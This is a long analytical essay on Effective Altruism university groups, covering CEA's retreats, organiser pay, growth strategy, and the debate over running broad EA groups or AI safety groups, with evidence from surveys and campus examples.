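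She was firmer about retreats, though she apologised to Banerjee because he had attended one of her team's events. She agreed that retreats vary widely in quality and that CEA could do more to make them humble and welcoming. But she thought they give people time, which ordinary life rarely does, to consider whether a big idea should change what they do. They also let people meet others who have made such a change, which makes it seem possible. She rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgement. Her own first few had been intense and she had often felt out of place, but she still thought them hugely valuable. It had helped that she could go home to friends who would argue with what she had heard.

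Having friends outside EA is a good safeguard after the retreat, but Banerjee's complaint was about what happened during it. McCurdy did not propose giving participants time to read or inviting speakers who disagreed. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality described another solution. The center's reasoning workshops had the same intense atmosphere, but they taught ways of thinking, and staff who were very worried about existential risk did not use the workshops to argue for working on it.

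### The argument over pay

Banerjee called his pay for leading the group "outrageous", though he did not give the amount. He said it had not made him take the role more seriously, and that most organisers came from wealthy families. He wanted funders to pay only students who needed the money, or to cut the rate to perhaps $15 an hour. He thought the funder should stop paying organisers if its own survey showed little or no benefit.

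Most of this money came from Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which, McCurdy pointed out, CEA did not run. The fellowship offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work and proportionally less for part-time work. Most part-time organisers worked 15 hours a week or less. Assuming a full-time year of 2,000 hours, the rate was $22.50 to $40 an hour. One commenter's college paid its student workers $9 to $10.

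Some readers feared that high pay would attract people who cared mainly about money, since a student club can't assess or remove its leaders as a company can. Another reader replied that organisers had to apply and be interviewed, and that nobody advertised the job on a public noticeboard. Perhaps a more serious worry is that pay can change the beliefs of sincere people. If organisers think funders prefer groups that promote AI safety, they may start emphasising it and later come to believe in its importance, partly so that their opinions match their work.

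McCurdy sympathised with paying according to need but said need was hard to track, so CEA had made its own stipends opt-in. She thought organisers shouldn't expect pay by default, and her team was considering ending stipends altogether. She had worked several part-time jobs at Yale, and being paid to run the group let her spend those hours on what she thought mattered most. In her last semester she no longer needed the money and turned it down. Her experience is a good case for helping students who would otherwise have to work elsewhere, but it does not resolve the worry about bias, because a student who needs the money has even more reason to keep the funder happy.

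### Organisers, members and growth

McCurdy later acknowledged that CEA had not consistently explained that its larger schemes put organisers ahead of members, although staff had said so at retreats and in parts of the training. Replying to a Forum user, she called this an oversight, said that CEA had not meant to deceive anyone, and apologised. The focus on organisers may help to explain why, in her reply to Banerjee, she wrote more about screening organisers than about what happened to their members. She says CEA now puts more effort into making whole groups good, though she still expects much of the value to come from a small, committed core. The CEA Groups Team likewise describes its current vision as helping university organisers run better groups.

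In 2025 CEA made growth a priority, which could have undone much of McCurdy's earlier advice. She led the growth work by then, and she asked organisers not to read too much into the change. She wrote that the 2022 post and the talk on pitfalls still applied, and that a group can defeat its own purpose by trying too hard to grow. She had once been more sceptical of growth, but now favoured a moderate amount while watching for scandals, worse reasoning and newcomers who might find nothing useful to do.

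Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, questioned the new priority on growth when the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) strategy, published that March, was discussed. He thought an influx of people who knew little about EA could lower morale among those already there. After FTX, he would have put more effort into governance, trust and an honest account of what went wrong. McCurdy replied that growth was not obviously good, and admitted that CEA might overemphasise it because CEA already had programmes for it. She said that growth included keeping existing members and helping them progress. She was "actively fighting" to rule out lowering the bar for events and programmes that required some prior knowledge of EA. Nanda concluded that they probably didn't disagree much about what to do, though he still found "growth" an unhelpful word for it.

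Chris Leong, another commenter, argued that people who embrace EA's principles are rarer than people who like one of its causes, and that a movement that grows slowly can teach those principles better. McCurdy answered with a study of New York University students, which suggested that those sympathetic to EA outnumbered those both sympathetic to it and familiar with it by more than five to one. She acknowledged the study's methodological limits. If it is roughly right, CEA could find many more suitable people without lowering its standards, but it would still have to teach them well.

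Harri Besceli, who worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, revived the argument in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026). He had managed CEA's grants to community builders, and judged groups mainly by examples of members who had gone on to potentially important jobs. He now thinks this was a mistake, because organisers' funding depended on the career decisions of the people they were advising. He would be wary of a university careers counsellor in that position. Many readers disagreed with his broader claim that EA is dying, which he based largely on his own impressions. His account of the grants is stronger because he made the decisions himself, although he says it is hard to know exactly what effect they had.

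McCurdy replied that EA should remain an open question, but that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She wants to measure whether people are acting, and accepts that any measure can distort behaviour once people aim for it. She also asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. Much of that evidence would have to come from people who left after a session or two and are unlikely to be reading the Forum.

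## Broad effective altruism groups or AI safety groups

By 2023 many student organisers thought AI risk might be the most important problem in the world, and had to decide whether an EA group was still the best thing to run. In the middle of that year, two experienced organisers published companion posts on the question. Both wrote for readers who already held that view of AI risk, and neither defended it.

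### The two posts of 2023

Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's EA group before helping to set up an AI safety group at MIT. He and his colleagues promoted AI safety and EA programmes at MIT about equally hard, but received about five times as many applications for the AI safety ones. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with significant research experience or top results in international competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, while very few took part in the EA ones. He thought the gaps at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge were similar but slightly smaller.

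A course about AI naturally attracts people who know about AI. Graduate students and professors had also shown more interest in AI safety groups. Organisers have to learn the subject, which makes it easier for them to move into research or policy later. They also don't have to persuade anyone to care equally about all people or about the distant future, because many who work full-time on AI risk have other motives. Jeyapragasan expected students to pick up much of what EA teaches anyway, since anyone who wants to reduce AI risk as much as possible has to compare research, policy and advocacy.

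He had doubts, though. The groups were too young to show whether early enthusiasm led to careers. Ethical commitment might matter more for lasting career changes than he supposed, because one person's chance of affecting AI risk is small and a student without altruistic motives might reasonably do something else. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to AI through EA. With AI so often in the news, students might also find the subject without a group. He still wanted AI safety groups to get more resources at the margin and EA groups to continue.

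McCurdy's companion post began as notes for a summit of organisers. She said it wasn't up to her usual standards, and that in an organiser's position she would be "pretty confused" about whether to switch. She thought both kinds of group could be very valuable. McCurdy focused on reasons not to run AI safety groups because Jeyapragasan was more positive about them, so her list is not an overall verdict. She wrote in the first person and did not claim to speak for CEA.

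She suggested that organisers see the two kinds of group as ends of a continuum and weigh four factors. The first was personal fit. A good EA organiser may lack the technical knowledge, or the fascination with machine learning, that researchers respond to. Since EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, she leaned towards thinking that an excellent EA group could produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. But organisers might be better suited to running an AI safety group than they expected, because people can learn, governance groups need different skills, and groups also need someone to do administrative work, such as sending emails on time.

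McCurdy argued that EA groups had lasted and had produced people who think carefully, including people who might run AI safety groups. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old and were at top universities, with unusually talented organisers and a lot of money, so their results might not last or be repeated elsewhere. She also worried that one kind of group would crowd out the other, as EA groups had once replaced student groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

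An EA group also keeps options open if another problem turns out to matter more, or if AI safety later needs people whom the subject doesn't attract. McCurdy granted that many successful movements focused on a single problem.

Her last factor was the risk of doing harm. Members might make AI more capable instead of safer. Clumsy students might damage the field's credibility with professors. And AI safety courses don't teach careful reasoning by default, whereas EA courses at least try to. She guessed that the effect on capabilities was small, because AI companies had no trouble hiring, but she was less sure about work on artificial general intelligence.

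McCurdy also objected to building an EA group in order to steer people into particular careers. This is in tension with her argument about personal fit, which compares the two kinds of group by how many AI safety workers they produce. An organiser who stays with EA to produce more AI safety workers will be tempted to steer members in the way she warns against.

Gledhill (2023), in *Why EA Community building*, defended EA groups on other grounds. He wanted people with EA values to be among those making decisions when AI becomes critical, but not an overwhelming majority, because they might trust each other too readily and ignore outsiders. One reader, Milena Canzler, asked why anyone should keep funding EA groups in general if funders were mainly interested in AI safety. Gledhill agreed that people who don't suit AI safety can still make the world substantially better, but that isn't a reason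 for a funder with narrower aims to support EA groups.

McCurdy and Jeyapragasan appeared together on a panel at EA Global: Boston later in 2023. The moderator called their posts "dueling", and McCurdy objected to the word. By then Jeyapragasan had moved closer to her view. He was surprised how many of the most involved people in his AI safety group either came from EA or joined it afterwards, and he thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs. He also expected governments to take over some of the worrying about AI, leaving EA to work on stranger questions such as whether digital minds can suffer. McCurdy said people could get into AI safety without going through EA first, and that it made sense for both kinds of group to exist.

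### CEA spins off its AI safety work

McCurdy's team was already helping both kinds of group. It had provided mentors to AI safety organisers through OSP for two semesters when CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn that support into a separate organisation. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) argued that these organisers needed help with technical training and a different way of communicating, while OSP's public identity was still tied to EA.

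In April 2024 McCurdy co-wrote the advertisement for a second founder. In it, CEA acknowledged that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups and that not everything had transferred well. CEA also said it was "leaving a lot of impact on the table" by not offering AI safety groups more specialised support. The new organisation, Kairos, launched that October. It took over the mentoring programme and a part-time research programme called SPAR, which pairs people early in their careers with AI safety researchers.

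In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed Kairos responsibility for funding most university AI safety groups as well, because it thought Kairos could give organisers more active support. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the resulting programme, which gives each group a mentor and $500 to start with, then a longer-term budget that its organisers draft with the mentor's help. Only selected graduate students may receive a stipend. The programme doesn't accept EA groups, which have to apply to CEA.

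### Do more applicants mean more impact?

An AI safety course could get five times as many applications as an EA course and have the same impact. Suppose the AI safety course gets 100 applicants and ten of them enter the field, but eight would have done so anyway. If the EA course gets 20 applicants and three enter the field, one of whom would have done so anyway, each course has added two people. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

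The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has published unusually detailed figures. In 2025–26 it received about 360 applications for its introductory fellowships and accepted about 170. Technical cohorts had shrunk by half by the end, and policy cohorts by about 15%. More than 15 members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs, in what the group calls an outlier year. Almost all of those likely to stay in the field had expressed interest in AI safety early on. The group may have sped up people who were already entering the field, which would make its counterfactual impact smaller than its placements suggest.

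An earlier result from Georgia Tech supports Jeyapragasan's position more. In early 2022 the university's EA group ran an AI safety course for 33 people, about 30 of whom had never engaged with the group before. About 15 finished the course planning to work in AI safety. Not everyone with such plans will follow through, but the course clearly reached people the EA group had missed. An organiser at Carnegie Mellon likewise saw little overlap between the people at AI safety events and those at EA events. If the two kinds of group attract different students, a university gains more from having both than application numbers alone would suggest.

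Some AI safety recruits end up working on capabilities. Jeyapragasan guessed that his kind of group produced about 20 units of safety research for every unit of capabilities research, though he didn't trust the figure. Several commenters found it too optimistic. They knew people who had applied for capabilities jobs alongside safety jobs, or had taken one after failing to find safety work. Nobody had systematic data, partly because students take years to reach such jobs.

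McCurdy's fear about professors has not come true at Georgia Tech. The group there met about eight new professors in 2025–26, and at least six promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. Jeyapragasan had noticed, as McCurdy had, that AI safety groups put less emphasis on truth-seeking. At a workshop in August 2024, nearly all the organisers who voted agreed that advertising should mention catastrophic risk. But only three or four agreed that they should be as truthful as possible in outreach, "including being ~doomy", and eight disagreed. The wording combines honesty with gloom, so it's hard to know which the eight were rejecting.

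### Is a student group the right model?

In 2022 George Stiffman argued that organisers shouldn't turn their groups towards AI safety. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research had attracted about 100 applicants per job. He doubted that anyone could sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members would find work. Clubs also spend much of their time on things other than training. He thought organisers would do better to leave their groups and help build a recruitment pipeline, with online courses and workshops shared by many universities.

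A student from Georgia Tech replied that the companies had so many applicants because their advertisements listed hardly any firm requirements. General AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are also hard to get, so an AI safety club could too.

McCurdy made a milder version of Stiffman's argument in her 2023 post and called it her weakest argument. She thought the field would find theorists, senior researchers and project managers through talent searches, doctoral programmes and workplace groups rather than through a social club for undergraduates. A club made more sense to her for EA, which is closer to a way of life, so friendships matter more. She made an exception for groups like those at Harvard and MIT, but thought organisers should copy them only if they could run a good research programme.

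AI safety groups have since moved somewhat closer to Stiffman's model. In October 2024 Covarrubias and a co-author published the views of organisers from 13 groups. Most favoured accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. Research projects inside groups had produced mixed results at best, and organisers generally preferred to send members to outside programmes such as SPAR.

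But they also wanted social events every week or two, and Georgia Tech's experience suggests that it still takes personal contact to change careers. About 40 people joined its cohorts for intensive technical training, which offered mentoring only on request, and only two still work with the group. Another student became an organiser soon after having dinner with a member, and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. The group calls one-to-one meetings its most underused tool. Stiffman was probably right that universities can share much of the training, but online material can't replace meeting students in person.

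### The "principles-first" case and its evidence

In her 2024 talk *Rekindling the Fire*, given as CEA's Head of Groups, McCurdy was much less confused. After FTX collapsed and AI safety groups began to do well, she had considered changing fields, and had then spent much of a year helping to create the organisation that became Kairos. By the time of the talk, she thought people had "overcorrected" towards AI safety and that some extra effort should go into EA groups.

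McCurdy used "principles-first" to describe groups built around a way of doing good instead of a particular cause. Her slides give four principles: helping more people rather than fewer; seeking the truth instead of defending your own ideas; helping whoever needs it most, whether or not they are like you; and accepting that you have to make choices because time and money are limited. She argued that people who hold these principles can change direction when the facts change, and that EA had taken pandemics and AI seriously before most of the world did. Ryan Kidd, who had led an EA group and then founded MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, told her that EA should empower altruistic people and not recruit for causes.

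She supported this with surveys. In *EA Survey 2022*, 36.8% of respondents said a group had helped them get involved in EA. That is a large share, though more named 80,000 Hours (58%) and personal contact (44%). The survey reached only people who had got involved, so it can't show how many others groups put off or failed to interest.

Open Philanthropy asked a more relevant question in 2020, when it surveyed people doing, or interested in, work on the long-term future. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that when respondents listed the few things that had affected them most, they named EA groups far more often than any other influence the survey tracked. But the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for about half of all groups' total impact, on a score based largely on respondents' ratings. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups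 they credited. The survey also deliberately focused on people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently. It shows that many successful people believe groups mattered to them, but it doesn't measure what a typical group achieves.

McCurdy also cited a newer Open Philanthropy survey, unreleased at the time, in which university groups came first, though she acknowledged that not all of them were EA groups. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, argue for AI safety groups using a 2023 survey that had the same main finding and may be the same survey. Most AI safety groups were new or did not yet exist when people with established careers were students, so these results can't show which kind of group works better now.

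Her list of 15 Yale alumni can't settle that either, since nobody knows how many of them would have reached such jobs anyway. She also mentions two former members who are not on the list. One leads one of the largest global health organisations connected with EA, and the other is a researcher at GiveWell. An AI safety group would have been unlikely to help either of them, and this is probably the most useful evidence from Yale for this debate.

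### Her forecast against 2025 and 2026

McCurdy ended her 2023 post with an "extremely rough guess" about what people might want to see in one to two years. The top 5 to 15 universities for AI would have well-run AI safety groups with part-time or full-time staff, who would train students and work with academics. Each would also have an EA group for cause prioritisation, which would care more about good reasoning than numbers. CEA would still help students start EA groups elsewhere.

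She was broadly right about the AI safety groups. There were about 70 worldwide by late 2024, up from almost none a few years earlier. Kairos listed 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries for autumn 2025. Chin and Rodskog count the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley among the field's strongest sources of talent. She was less accurate about paid staff, since Pathfinder gives stipends only to some graduate students.

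Growth beyond the leading campuses has been slower. In July 2026 Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Duke, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania had none. A group usually started only when a student already knew about AI safety, had heard that support existed and was willing to do the work, so the two are now using money from Kairos to search for founders. Many earlier AI safety groups grew out of EA groups. If direct searches work, the field will depend less on EA groups for its organisers, which would weaken one of McCurdy's reasons for keeping EA groups.

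Some AI safety groups have outlasted their founders' first years. Georgia Tech's group was still active in April 2026, when the university described a second-year student as the group's co-director. But the organisers of the 13 groups called succession a significant challenge, and EA groups struggle with it too. An organiser at the University of Chicago has since written that many EA groups fail for lack of successors, and named Stanford, Michigan and Brown as places that were looking for them. McCurdy's claim that EA groups last is true of EA groups as a whole, but much less reliable for any one campus.

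The same organiser reported that many EA groups had shut down or shrunk, and that others he'd spoken to attributed much of this to people leaving for AI safety groups. McCurdy had feared this, but the report is second-hand and includes no count. In the Netherlands, about 291 people completed introductory fellowships at university EA groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. FTX collapsed in between, so AI safety groups may have had little to do with the fall. Of the AI safety organisers at the 2024 workshop, nine disagreed that it was fine to hold joint social events with their university's EA club, and three or four agreed.
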